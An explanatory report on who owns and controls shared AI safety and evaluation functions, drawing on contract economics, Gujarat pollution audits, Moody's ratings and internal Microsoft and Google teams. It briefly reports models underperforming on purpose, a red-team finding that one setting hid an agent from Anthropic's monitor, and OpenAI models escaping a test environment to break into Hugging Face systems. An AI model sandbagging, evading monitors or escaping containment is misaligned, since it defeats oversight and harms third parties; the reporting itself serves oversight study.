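# Ownership and independence of shared AI safety and evaluation functions

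## What is a shared safety or evaluation function, and what does owning one mean?

A shared safety or evaluation function is a team, board or organisation that does safety or evaluation work for two or more units of a company, or for two or more separate organisations. In artificial intelligence, most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared function can be a group of testers inside one of those companies, a government institute, or a nonprofit with access to several companies. The function's owner is the party with the final say over its budget, leadership and existence. Its clients are the units and organisations whose systems it tests or advises on, whether or not they pay.

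The owner and the client are often different parties, and sometimes rivals. In frontier AI, the companies under test currently hold most of the control. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that these companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to loosen some of that control by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems.

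### What these functions do

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by finding exploitable flaws in software or planning laboratory work with a pathogen. Testers often want a version of the model without its safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do when it refuses to answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving this access to outside groups that tested OpenAI's models on biology and cybersecurity. Some groups could also read the model's written reasoning, which helps testers catch a model that underperforms on purpose.

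Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system or its safeguards fail. In March 2026, one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a Californian nonprofit) spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among other flaws, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting hid an agent from it entirely.

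In a release review, people weigh the test results and the safeguards before a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says a company's internal teams usually make two assessments, one of what the model can do and one of whether the mitigations suffice. An incident investigation starts after something goes wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

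None of this work certifies that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too immature for that and sees independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

### Why organisations share them

Few people can do this work, and according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models. Careful work is also expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of its four levels of assurance would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and the top two, with continuous access, might cost several million dollars a year. These are guesses about a service that barely exists, but even the low end is a lot for a small developer to spend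 on one model.

Some tests also need equipment that few organisations own. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous they could become if an attacker retrained them for harm. This took large-scale retraining experiments, and OpenAI concluded that outside assessors would do better to review its methods and results than to repeat the work. The assessors got changes made to the final procedure, but they were still reviewing an experiment that OpenAI had run on its own machines.

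Another reason to share these functions is that, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor who works with several developers can compare them directly, spot a weakness common to all of them and apply a good fix from one to the others. Governments have a similar interest in sharing across borders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, exists to build common ways of measuring advanced AI.

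Sharing a team is attractive when no other team has the people and machines to do the work, but that also makes it hard for clients to leave. A client unhappy with the service has no alternative, and everyone who relies on the team must accept the owner's decisions about it.

### Ownership as a set of rights

Everyday talk treats ownership as one thing. For a safety function it helps to take it apart into seven rights:

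- **Budget:** deciding how much money the function gets, for how long and on what conditions.
- **Hiring and dismissal:** appointing the head, and removing the head or the staff.
- **Scope:** choosing the systems, the risks and the methods. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call the power to decide what evaluators test, and how, *design authority*. Within it they separate framework authority (setting what counts as harm and how to score it) from content authority (adding tasks, data or languages to a framework that someone else has set).
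- **Infrastructure:** controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on. This is *infrastructure authority*, and it overlaps with the budget wherever one party supplies both.
- **Publication:** deciding whether findings come out, and in what words. *Editorial control* is the right to decide what a published evaluation says.
- **Stop power:** delaying or blocking a training run, an internal use or a release.
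- **Sale or closure:** transferring the function to someone else, or ending it.

The owner, as defined above, has the last word on the budget, the leadership and closure. The remaining rights can lie almost anywhere.

In a hypothetical case, Company A has a team of twelve testers, and Company B, a smaller rival with no testers, buys a third of the team's time under a yearly contract. A pays the salaries, appoints the head, and is the only company that can sell the team or shut it down. A's safety director chooses the risk areas to test and sets the scoring rules for both companies, though B may add its own tasks. Each company provides the computing power and model access for tests on its own systems, and can withdraw them with a week's notice. B decides what anyone may publish about its models. Each company has its own release board that can stop a release, and no tester votes on either board.

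A is clearly the owner. Suppose A brings a launch forward by a month and puts all twelve testers on its own model. B's contract guarantees testing hours but not dates, so B releases its model based on last quarter's results. B has lost the test it needed, even though nobody altered or suppressed a finding. Or suppose the team finds that B's model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. B can keep the finding private, release the model anyway and cut off the team's access before a retest. Although A is the owner, it has no right to prevent any of this.

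Real arrangements split the rights in similar ways. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let outside assessors reuse their work in noncommercial research, but only after OpenAI had approved the publication in writing. Assessors could therefore apply their own methods but could not decide alone what to publish. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors changed the limits on publication. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

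A party that is neither owner nor client can also hold a right. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the Trump administration lifted a block on transferring American models to the British institute in autumn 2026. Britain owned the evaluator and American companies owned the models, but the US government controlled whether testing could start.

Stop power is the right that outside evaluators are least likely to have. Charnock and colleagues set out four options for an embedded evaluator with a serious concern: having no formal procedure, reporting to a senior employee, reporting to an oversight body such as the board, or reporting to a government. In all four, someone other than the evaluator decides whether to halt anything.

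### Six forms of ownership

Sorting functions by who has the final say gives six forms.

| Form of ownership | Final say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the same company | The company's management | OpenAI's internal teams, which test its models under its Preparedness Framework |
| Linked organisation | A parent, partner or controlling body | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in a group that joins a nonprofit foundation to a company |
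| Company with a stake in the results | That company's management | Faculty, the Accenture business that evaluates Anthropic's models |
| Government | Ministers and officials | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Industry body | The member companies | The Frontier Model Forum, which issues guidance on outside assessments |
| Independent nonprofit | Its own board | METR |

Real cases do not always fit into one row. Accenture, a consulting company, owns Faculty, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* adds that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic believes the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also earns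 money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. It therefore has at least two commercial reasons to care how the evaluations turn out, even though Anthropic does not own it.

Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own assessors can see a great deal but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but too little access to judge the risk. They consider internal audit units too dependent to give credible assurance on their own, even though these units have some freedom from product teams. Embedded evaluation is an attempt to give assessors an insider's access without having the company employ them.

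### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and an evaluator may have one kind of independence while lacking another.

*Financial independence* means that the function's income does not depend on the party it tests or on what it finds. OpenAI pledges never to tie payment to results. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Other professions also look at how much of a firm's income comes from one client, and typically treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as a warning level. A firm that specializes in auditing frontier developers might struggle to stay below that level because there are so few of them. Grants avoid this problem, but a proposal for a pooled industry fund, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that philanthropic support is unpredictable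 and too small.

*Operational independence* means that the function can choose its methods, get the access and time it needs, and repeat a test without asking a favour. Outside evaluators often lack this independence. In a separate paper on access, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that these evaluators frequently work with limited model access, information and time. Adan and colleagues include the ability to run and repeat tests in their definition of independent evaluation. Their study of African projects and international joint tests found that authority over design without authority over infrastructure never brought more than partial independence.

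*Editorial independence* means that the evaluator controls what its report says. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and having the evaluator state whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

*Personal independence* concerns whether the individual evaluators hold shares in the company under test, used to work there, hope to work there, or have close ties to people who do. Strict rules are difficult in a field this small because many qualified experts own equity in a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

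METR shows why the four need to be assessed separately. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which is a strong claim to financial independence. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of what The Straits Times describes as ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's financial accounts cannot answer that objection, because it is about people. During the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood also could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, an operational limit unrelated to their funding.

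### Mandate, drift and capture

A function's *mandate* is what it is for and whom it serves, whether written down or only understood. *Drift* is a growing gap between what the function does and what its mandate requires or its clients need. *Capture* is one kind of drift, in which the function comes to serve the interest of one party, usually the owner or the party it tests.

The invented team could drift in at least three directions. One is towards its owner, if its test plan gradually comes to follow A's launch calendar. Brundage and colleagues describe a more direct version inside companies, where safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a deadline. Another is towards a client, if B's fee becomes the money the team can least afford to lose and the testers start to give B the benefit of the doubt, even though nobody has asked them to. Adan and colleagues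 draw on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure and who may avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, without any explicit censorship.

The team's own research interests can also influence which work it does. Testers may prefer to invent a new measure of deception, because it makes a good paper, even when both companies need last year's tests rerun on this month's model. In their survey of outside assessment up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most of the effort went into what models can do and, increasingly, into tendencies such as deception, with comparatively little on how companies govern risk or on their safety culture. Researchers' preferences may explain some of this pattern, but so may access, since a company can hand over a model far more easily than its board minutes. The survey does not separate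 the two explanations.

A function can also drift without changing its behaviour. A team that runs the same tests every year falls behind if its clients' products change, which is one reason Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to review a finding again whenever the developer updates the model. Whether a gap counts as drift depends on the mandate. Kalkar and colleagues think that independent verification should serve the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI as well as the few companies that build frontier models. If an evaluator's mandate names only the developers, however, it has not drifted by ignoring everyone else, and any objection should be to the mandate.

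## Why would ownership change what the function tests and reports, and has the effect been measured?

No mandate covers every case. Its writer cannot list in January the models a testing team will meet by December, or settle which test should give way when two launches fall in the same week. Economists were studying such gaps in contracts by the 1970s, often in those between buyers and suppliers. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines owning something as holding the residual rights over it.

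Their simplest example is a printing press. A publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns something that would make a second run profitable. If the contract has no clause on extra runs, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. In the invented case of the twelve testers, Company B was in the publisher's position. Its contract set no dates, so Company A could decide when B's tests took place.

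A might promise to interfere only when there is a good reason. Grossman and Hart explain that such a promise is hard to make binding because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could spell out in advance. An owner can give up particular powers, for instance by fixing the budget for two years or signing away the right to edit reports. Those powers become specific rights, but the owner keeps every power the parties didn't think of.

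Their formal model has two periods. In the first, two managers each invest in the relationship in ways that no contract can describe, such as learning how the other side works. In the second, they learn the circumstances and bargain over what to do. The model assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that both sides have the same information, so they always reach the efficient decision. Ownership still matters because it affects how much each side gains from the bargain and therefore how much it invests beforehand. B may hesitate to spend six months building a secure test environment for A's testers if A can later withdraw them or raise the price. The testers have less reason to learn the oddities of B's systems if A may reassign them at any time. The resulting harm is poor preparation, which occurs long before any visible dispute.

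For most of the paper, Grossman and Hart assume that owning a company does not by itself let anyone see more of it, since a buyer could arrange the same audit by contract. In a footnote, they allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case ownership affects what people know. AI evaluation often resembles the case in the footnote. If a contract gives testers ten days with a model, and on the ninth day they see something odd and want the training logs, the company that owns the logs decides whether they get them.

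### Why a team leans towards its owner

Residual rights determine who decides when the contract has a gap, but a team can also drift towards its owner without anyone deciding that it should. Economists call someone who wants work done the principal and whoever does it the agent. In *Common Agency* (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed an agent with several principals, each of whom offers rewards without controlling what the others offer. They showed that the agent's choice is efficient only where the principals, acting together, could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost. Otherwise, the agent does something different from what would serve the group best.

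A shared testing team is an agent of this kind, and its principals have unequal means of rewarding it. B can renew a contract or let it lapse. A sets the salaries, chooses who gets promoted and decides how many testers there will be next year.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), added that rewards affect how people divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, paying for those parts draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can therefore be better than a bonus. In AI evaluation, a manager can easily count how many reports came out before launch day. A report that found nothing is much harder to judge, because it may look the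 same whether the testers searched for three weeks or an afternoon.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how far a moderate preference can move the work. A team has 100 test days, and spends x of them on its owner's systems and the rest on a client's. Early days find more than later ones, so let the value of testing grow with the square root of the days spent. The team picks x to make this sum as large as possible:

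w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x)

Here w is the weight the team puts on the owner's systems. The split is best when an extra day is worth the same on either side, which gives x = 100w² / (w² + (1 − w)²). With equal weights (w = 0.5), the team splits its time 50/50. With w = 0.75, it spends 90 days on the owner and 10 on the client.

A three-to-one preference has led to a nine-to-one split of testing days. The value of the client's testing falls from about 7.1 to 3.2, the value of the owner's rises from about 7.1 to 9.5, and the unweighted total falls by about 11%. Every report can still be accurate, but the client's is based on only ten days of work. Unless someone tells the client that the other ninety days went to the owner's testing, it may take a short list of problems as good news.

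The exact figures depend on the assumption that value grows with the square root of the days. If it grew with the logarithm, the same weight would give 75/25. A contract that reserved 30 days for the client would hold the split at 70/30 in the original example, whatever the team's preferences. Reserved days are a specific right in Grossman and Hart's sense.

### Too lenient or too strict

Ownership can also affect how much evidence it takes to stop a release. A decision-maker might block a release when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the loss from delay. If the harm would be 100 units and the loss from delay 5, anyone who counts both in full will block at any probability above 5%. An owner who bears only part of the harm, or only part of the loss from delay, will use a different threshold.

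| Who decides | Harm it bears | Delay cost it bears | Blocks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every cost | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| An owner who bears some of the harm and all of the delay | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| An owner who bears all of the harm and little of the delay | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The owner with the 12.5% threshold resembles a company that sells the model. It loses revenue for every week of delay, while other people would suffer most of the damage from an accident. The owner with the 1% threshold is closer to a ministry that expects the public to blame it for any disaster and would lose little from three months of missed sales.

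Suppose the testers put the probability at 8%. The expected harm is 8 units, which exceeds the 5-unit cost of delay, but the company counts only 3.2 units of harm and releases the model. If the probability is instead 3%, the expected harm is less than the cost of delay, but the ministry counts only 1 unit of that cost and blocks the model. Both owners believe the test results, and neither has to be dishonest. Moving the function from a company to a government could therefore replace mistaken releases with mistaken blocks.

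The arithmetic assumes that a delay removes the danger and that everyone agrees on the probability. In practice, evaluators have to estimate that probability, and the owner influences their estimate by setting how many days they have for testing. Evaluators without stop power face a smaller version of the same choice whenever they must decide whether to put a doubtful result in the summary or an appendix.

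### Why independence can cost information

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a reason for caution about making the function independent of everybody. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. A release board may have every right to stop a launch, but if it has read only a two-page summary from the product team, the product team has most of the real authority.

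In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort finding out which of several projects is worth doing. A superior who finds out can overrule the subordinate, but one who doesn't is better off accepting the subordinate's recommendation. Giving the subordinate more real authority therefore encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control.

Both tight control by an owner and independence from the company can limit what a safety function learns. Testers who expect their manager to overrule them have less reason to investigate closely, so an owner who keeps tight control may learn less from its own team. The people who know a system best work for the company being tested, and they may speak less freely to an outside evaluator with the power to block, since a frank remark could delay their product. An evaluator separate from them may also lose touch with their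 work in other ways. METR and Redwood Research did not have to please an owner at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they depended on OpenAI for what they could see.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision and having several superiors. Several superiors could therefore give a shared team more freedom, since no single one may have the time or standing to check everything it does. In Bernheim and Whinston's setting, competing rewards would pull the same team in different directions. Which effect is larger depends on how unequal the superiors are, and theory cannot tell us that. The most useful measurements come from two older kinds of evaluator, pollution auditors and credit rating agencies.

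### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

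The system had serious formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But the regulator had such a low opinion of the reports that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the researchers' estimate of what the measurements alone should cost, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

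In two regions, 473 factories had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers worked with the regulator to assign about half of them at random to a new system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
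| Who checked the readings | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings in unannounced visits |

To see how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter (soot and dust from the boiler stack), the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance.

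Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. But they were still not fully honest, since 39% of their particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same factories.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and the researchers could not distinguish the increase from chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave the factories furthest over the limit the most reason to respond to accurate reports. Factories with readings over ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost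 their power supply in more than 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for those less than 50% over the limit.

The 0.21 reduction is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They give reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those factories' earlier violations. Still, the size of the benefit is less certain than the change in reporting.

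The colleges did not find the same cluster of readings just under the limit. They would have if factories were cleaning up exactly as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit where most factories could meet it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This suggests that the change in reporting was not just due to the new system attracting more honest auditors. A narrower comparison, using only the factories that the colleges had revisited, points in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

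The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes because every factory in the reformed group got all four. There are hints about two of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, although that comparison was not randomized. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate, even at factories under the old system. Duflo and colleagues think the changes work best together. If a factory can still choose its auditor, rechecks are a weak deterrent because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Higher pay without rechecks does not discourage auditors from inventing readings.

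The experiment took away the factories' power to choose and pay their auditors, and added a check that neither side controlled. It did not change ownership, because the factories never owned the audit firms. It is still the closest thing to a test of whether those powers matter for AI, where the developers being tested now hold most of them. The finding most applicable to AI is that the same auditors reported differently depending on who had hired them, so a good record elsewhere does not guarantee a candid report under a bad contract. Gujarat had also tried the familiar remedies of certifying and rotating auditors, but these had not prevented widespread false reporting.

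Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, which might be reassuring because there are few AI evaluators. But they add that recent American history shows even very concentrated markets, including credit rating, failing to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

Other parts of the reform would be much harder to copy. A college could return to the same chimney about ten days later with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI developer may have changed the model or its safeguards by then, and the second tester would need the developer's permission to access it. Many dangerous capabilities also have no agreed limit to compare a result with. Rechecking is most practical for automated tests on a saved version of a model. Three weeks of creative attacks by a skilled person are harder to repeat, because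 a second person may try honestly and still not find the same flaw.

Random assignment also needs more developers and evaluators than AI has. The first year of the experiment involved 42 audit firms doing fairly standard work. In AI, with only a handful of each, a lottery might assign a group that specialises in hacking to test a model's knowledge of virology. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and learning a developer's internal systems probably takes at least as much effort.

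The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluation, because it requires a true value to compare the report with. If an AI evaluator earned a bonus for each flaw it found, Holmström and Milgrom's argument would apply in full, and its staff might report trivial flaws while leaving a serious one unexamined. The pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would change who selects and pays AI assessors. In Gujarat those two changes came with rechecks, and nobody knows what the changes would have achieved without the rechecks.

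### Moody's and the companies its shareholders owned

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and investors and regulators rely on their grades. In 1984 a Californian bank, Security Pacific, wanted to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest agency. The Federal Reserve discouraged the deal by ruling that Duff and Phelps would have to stop publishing ratings if the bank bought it, since the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers. After that, regulators paid little attention to who owned the agencies.

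Moody's, one of the two largest, became a separate listed company in October 2000. From 2001 to 2010 two investment firms held large stakes in it throughout: Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, with 16.4% on average, and Davis Selected Advisors with 6.9%. Both also owned shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings to the important companies in those portfolios than its rivals did. The detailed figures come from the earlier working paper, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*

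The researchers compared the grades that Moody's and its closest competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave to the same 9,550 new bonds issued between 2001 and 2010. A recession or a bad year for the borrower should affect both grades, so subtracting one from the other should mostly remove its effect. They classed 927 of the bonds as related to Moody's because the issuer was a substantial and lasting holding of a shareholder that had kept at least 5% of Moody's for three years. Only Berkshire and Davis ever held that much of Moody's for that long.

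Moody's rated the related bonds 0.467 of a notch higher than S&P did, after the researchers controlled for company and bond characteristics. A notch is one step on the rating scale, so the gap is equivalent to Moody's raising nearly half of these bonds by one step. The gap came from lenient ratings at Moody's rather than harsh ones at S&P, and it remained when the researchers compared Moody's with Fitch, the third-largest agency. It rose to 0.73 of a notch for the 10% of portfolio companies in which the shareholders held the largest stakes. It was also larger for Berkshire's companies than for those of Davis, which owned less of Moody's.

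Moody's also took 71 days longer than S&P to downgrade related bonds when both agencies eventually made the same downgrade. Kedia and colleagues estimate that a one-notch advantage lowered a bond's interest rate by 0.26 percentage points. Half a notch therefore saved the borrower about $400,000 a year on an average issue of $325 million. Investors did not seem to discount the higher grade when the bond was related to Moody's.

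Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's did not favour new bonds from companies in the two portfolios before it became a listed company, but clearly did once the ownership tie existed. This counts against the explanation that Berkshire is good at picking sound companies and Moody's noticed the same qualities. Other evidence counts against the possibility that Moody's knew more about these companies and was right to rate them higher. If so, the more favourable ratings should have gone to companies with a lower estimated risk of default, and they did not. Nor did the price of insurance against default react more strongly to Moody's rating changes for related companies than to its other changes.

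That evidence against superior information is indirect. The best test of a rating is whether the borrower pays, and none of the related new bonds defaulted within two years. The study shows that Moody's was more generous than its competitors, but not which of them was right.

Fees are harder to rule out as an explanation. Borrowers pay the agencies for their own ratings, and *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) sets out the long-standing concern that this encourages generous grades whoever owns the agency. Berkshire tends to hold large companies, which may also be valuable customers of Moody's. The researchers adjusted for the size of the company and of the bond issue, but these are only rough proxies for the fees Moody's hoped to earn. The advantage grew with the size of the shareholders' stakes and with how long they had held them, which supports the ownership explanation.

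Companies linked to large shareholders that stayed for less than three years got no significant advantage. Kedia and colleagues take this as a sign that Moody's cared only about long-term owners. But their definition needs three years of data, so before late 2003 even Berkshire and Davis count as short-term shareholders. The favourable treatment may have taken a few years to develop, in which case other changes at Moody's over the same period could more easily explain it. Former employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that the company had gone from resembling an academic department to caring about revenue above all, and that it rewarded compliant analysts with promotions and stock options.

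The study also has thousands of bonds but only two owners. The researchers looked for the same pattern at S&P, whose parent company, McGraw-Hill, had one comparable shareholder, Goldman Sachs, for just three quarters. They called the evidence significant in the working paper but weak in the published article. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimates what ratings Berkshire's companies would have received if Moody's had not gone public, and also reports lasting inflation. It supports the finding with a different method, but it covers the same agency, owner and event.

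Moody's told the Financial Times that its share ownership did not affect its ratings and that it kept its analysts well apart from its commercial staff. According to Emory Business, Rajgopal sees "a lot of statistical smoke", but the study does not prove that analysts deliberately favoured anyone. Intent may matter less than it seems, because large shareholdings are public. An analyst who knows that the firm's biggest owner also has a big stake in a borrower can resolve a close call in the borrower's favour without being told to. Kedia and colleagues suggest several ways analysts could have learned of the owners' interests, from routine contact with shareholders to a borrower mentioning its investors, but they did not observe any of them.

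For AI, the nearest parallel is an evaluator whose investors also hold stakes in the developers it tests. The Moody's case suggests looking for small favours spread over many judgement calls and for delayed bad news, both much harder to spot than a suppressed report. It also suggests that a commercial tie through a third party can matter even when the company under test owns no part of the evaluator. The half-notch has no meaning outside bond ratings. Moody's was also a listed company under pressure to increase profits, and neither its case nor that of the Gujarat auditors provides much evidence about nonprofits or government institutes. Both studies tested for leniency, so they provide no evidence for the overcautious owner in the threshold example.

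Kedia and colleagues could detect an average difference of half a step because S&P had graded the same bonds on an equivalent scale. Outside evaluators of AI rarely produce results that can be compared this way. They often test different versions of a model, with different access and methods, and describe the results in prose. If one of them favoured its investors as slightly as Moody's apparently did, nobody could detect it from its reports alone. A second evaluator would also have to test the same version for the same risks and score it in the same way.

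## What happens inside a company when one unit runs safety for the others?

When a safety team is a unit of the company it serves, senior management holds the residual rights and can move it, split it up or close it. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all used this power on central safety or responsible-AI teams since 2023. Much of what outsiders know about these changes comes from leaked memos and unhappy staff, so changes that nobody minded are probably missing from the record.

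### How a central team takes in work

Microsoft's AI Red Team tests products from all over the company. It started in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on more than 80 of its operations, which covered over 100 products, including language models, Copilot assistants and plugins. An operation goes roughly like this:

1. The testers work out what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises patient records needs closer attention than the same model used as a writing aid.
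2. They choose whom to imitate. This may be an attacker, such as a scammer, or an ordinary user who is in distress and gets a harmful answer.
3. They decide which kinds of damage to look for, such as dangerous content or access to private data, and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it.
4. They attack the whole product as well as the model inside it, often with simple methods, because real attackers rarely bother with sophisticated ones.
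5. They use software to send large numbers of prompts and score the replies. People handle what needs judgement, such as medical content or a language the scoring tool handles badly.
6. They record the weakness and its likely impact, the product group repairs it, and the testers try again. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several such rounds.

In one operation, the testers examined an application that used a language model to process videos. They found an outdated video-handling component and used a specially made file to get the server to send requests inside the company's network. Testing the language model alone would have missed this ordinary software flaw.

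The red team depends on the product group to provide a working system and then to fix the weaknesses the team finds. The paper has far more on finding weaknesses than on how the team chooses between products that need testing in the same month, or what it can do if a product group declines to make a repair. Management's priorities would have the most influence on those two decisions. The team was also describing its own work, although it acknowledges healthy scepticism about how well AI red teaming works.

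### Microsoft closes one team and keeps two

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off another central team, called ethics and society, as part of 10,000 job cuts. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, current and former employees said this left nobody dedicated to tying the company's AI principles closely to product design. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. Mackie (2023) reports in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* that Microsoft dispersed the team and later eliminated it, largely because its chief executive and chief technology officer wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers sooner.

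The red team and the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, carried on. In its reply, Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said that people in its product groups were now accountable for its AI principles (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*).

Microsoft later published staffing figures that bear on this defence. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The company's 2024 transparency report put the total at over 400, more than half of them full time. So staffing seems to have grown in the months after the closure. But these are Microsoft's own counts, the company gave no comparable figure from before the closure, and it is unclear from the totals whether anyone took over the closed team's specific work.

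### Google moves its teams three times

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, checked other groups' projects against the company's AI principles. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which relays reporting by WIRED, reports that the team was in the compliance office within global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team* reports that it had about 30 people and completed over 500 reviews in 2023. That is roughly 17 per member, so many of the reviews were probably brief.

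One of those reviews concerned Bard, Google's first public chatbot. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended against releasing it, and that RESIN's head, Jen Gennai, removed their recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the document. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. On either account, the reviewers could not block the release, and their manager could edit what they wrote.

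In early 2024 Gennai left, and Google transferred 90% of the team to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, so most of the staff stayed in the same division but got new managers. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

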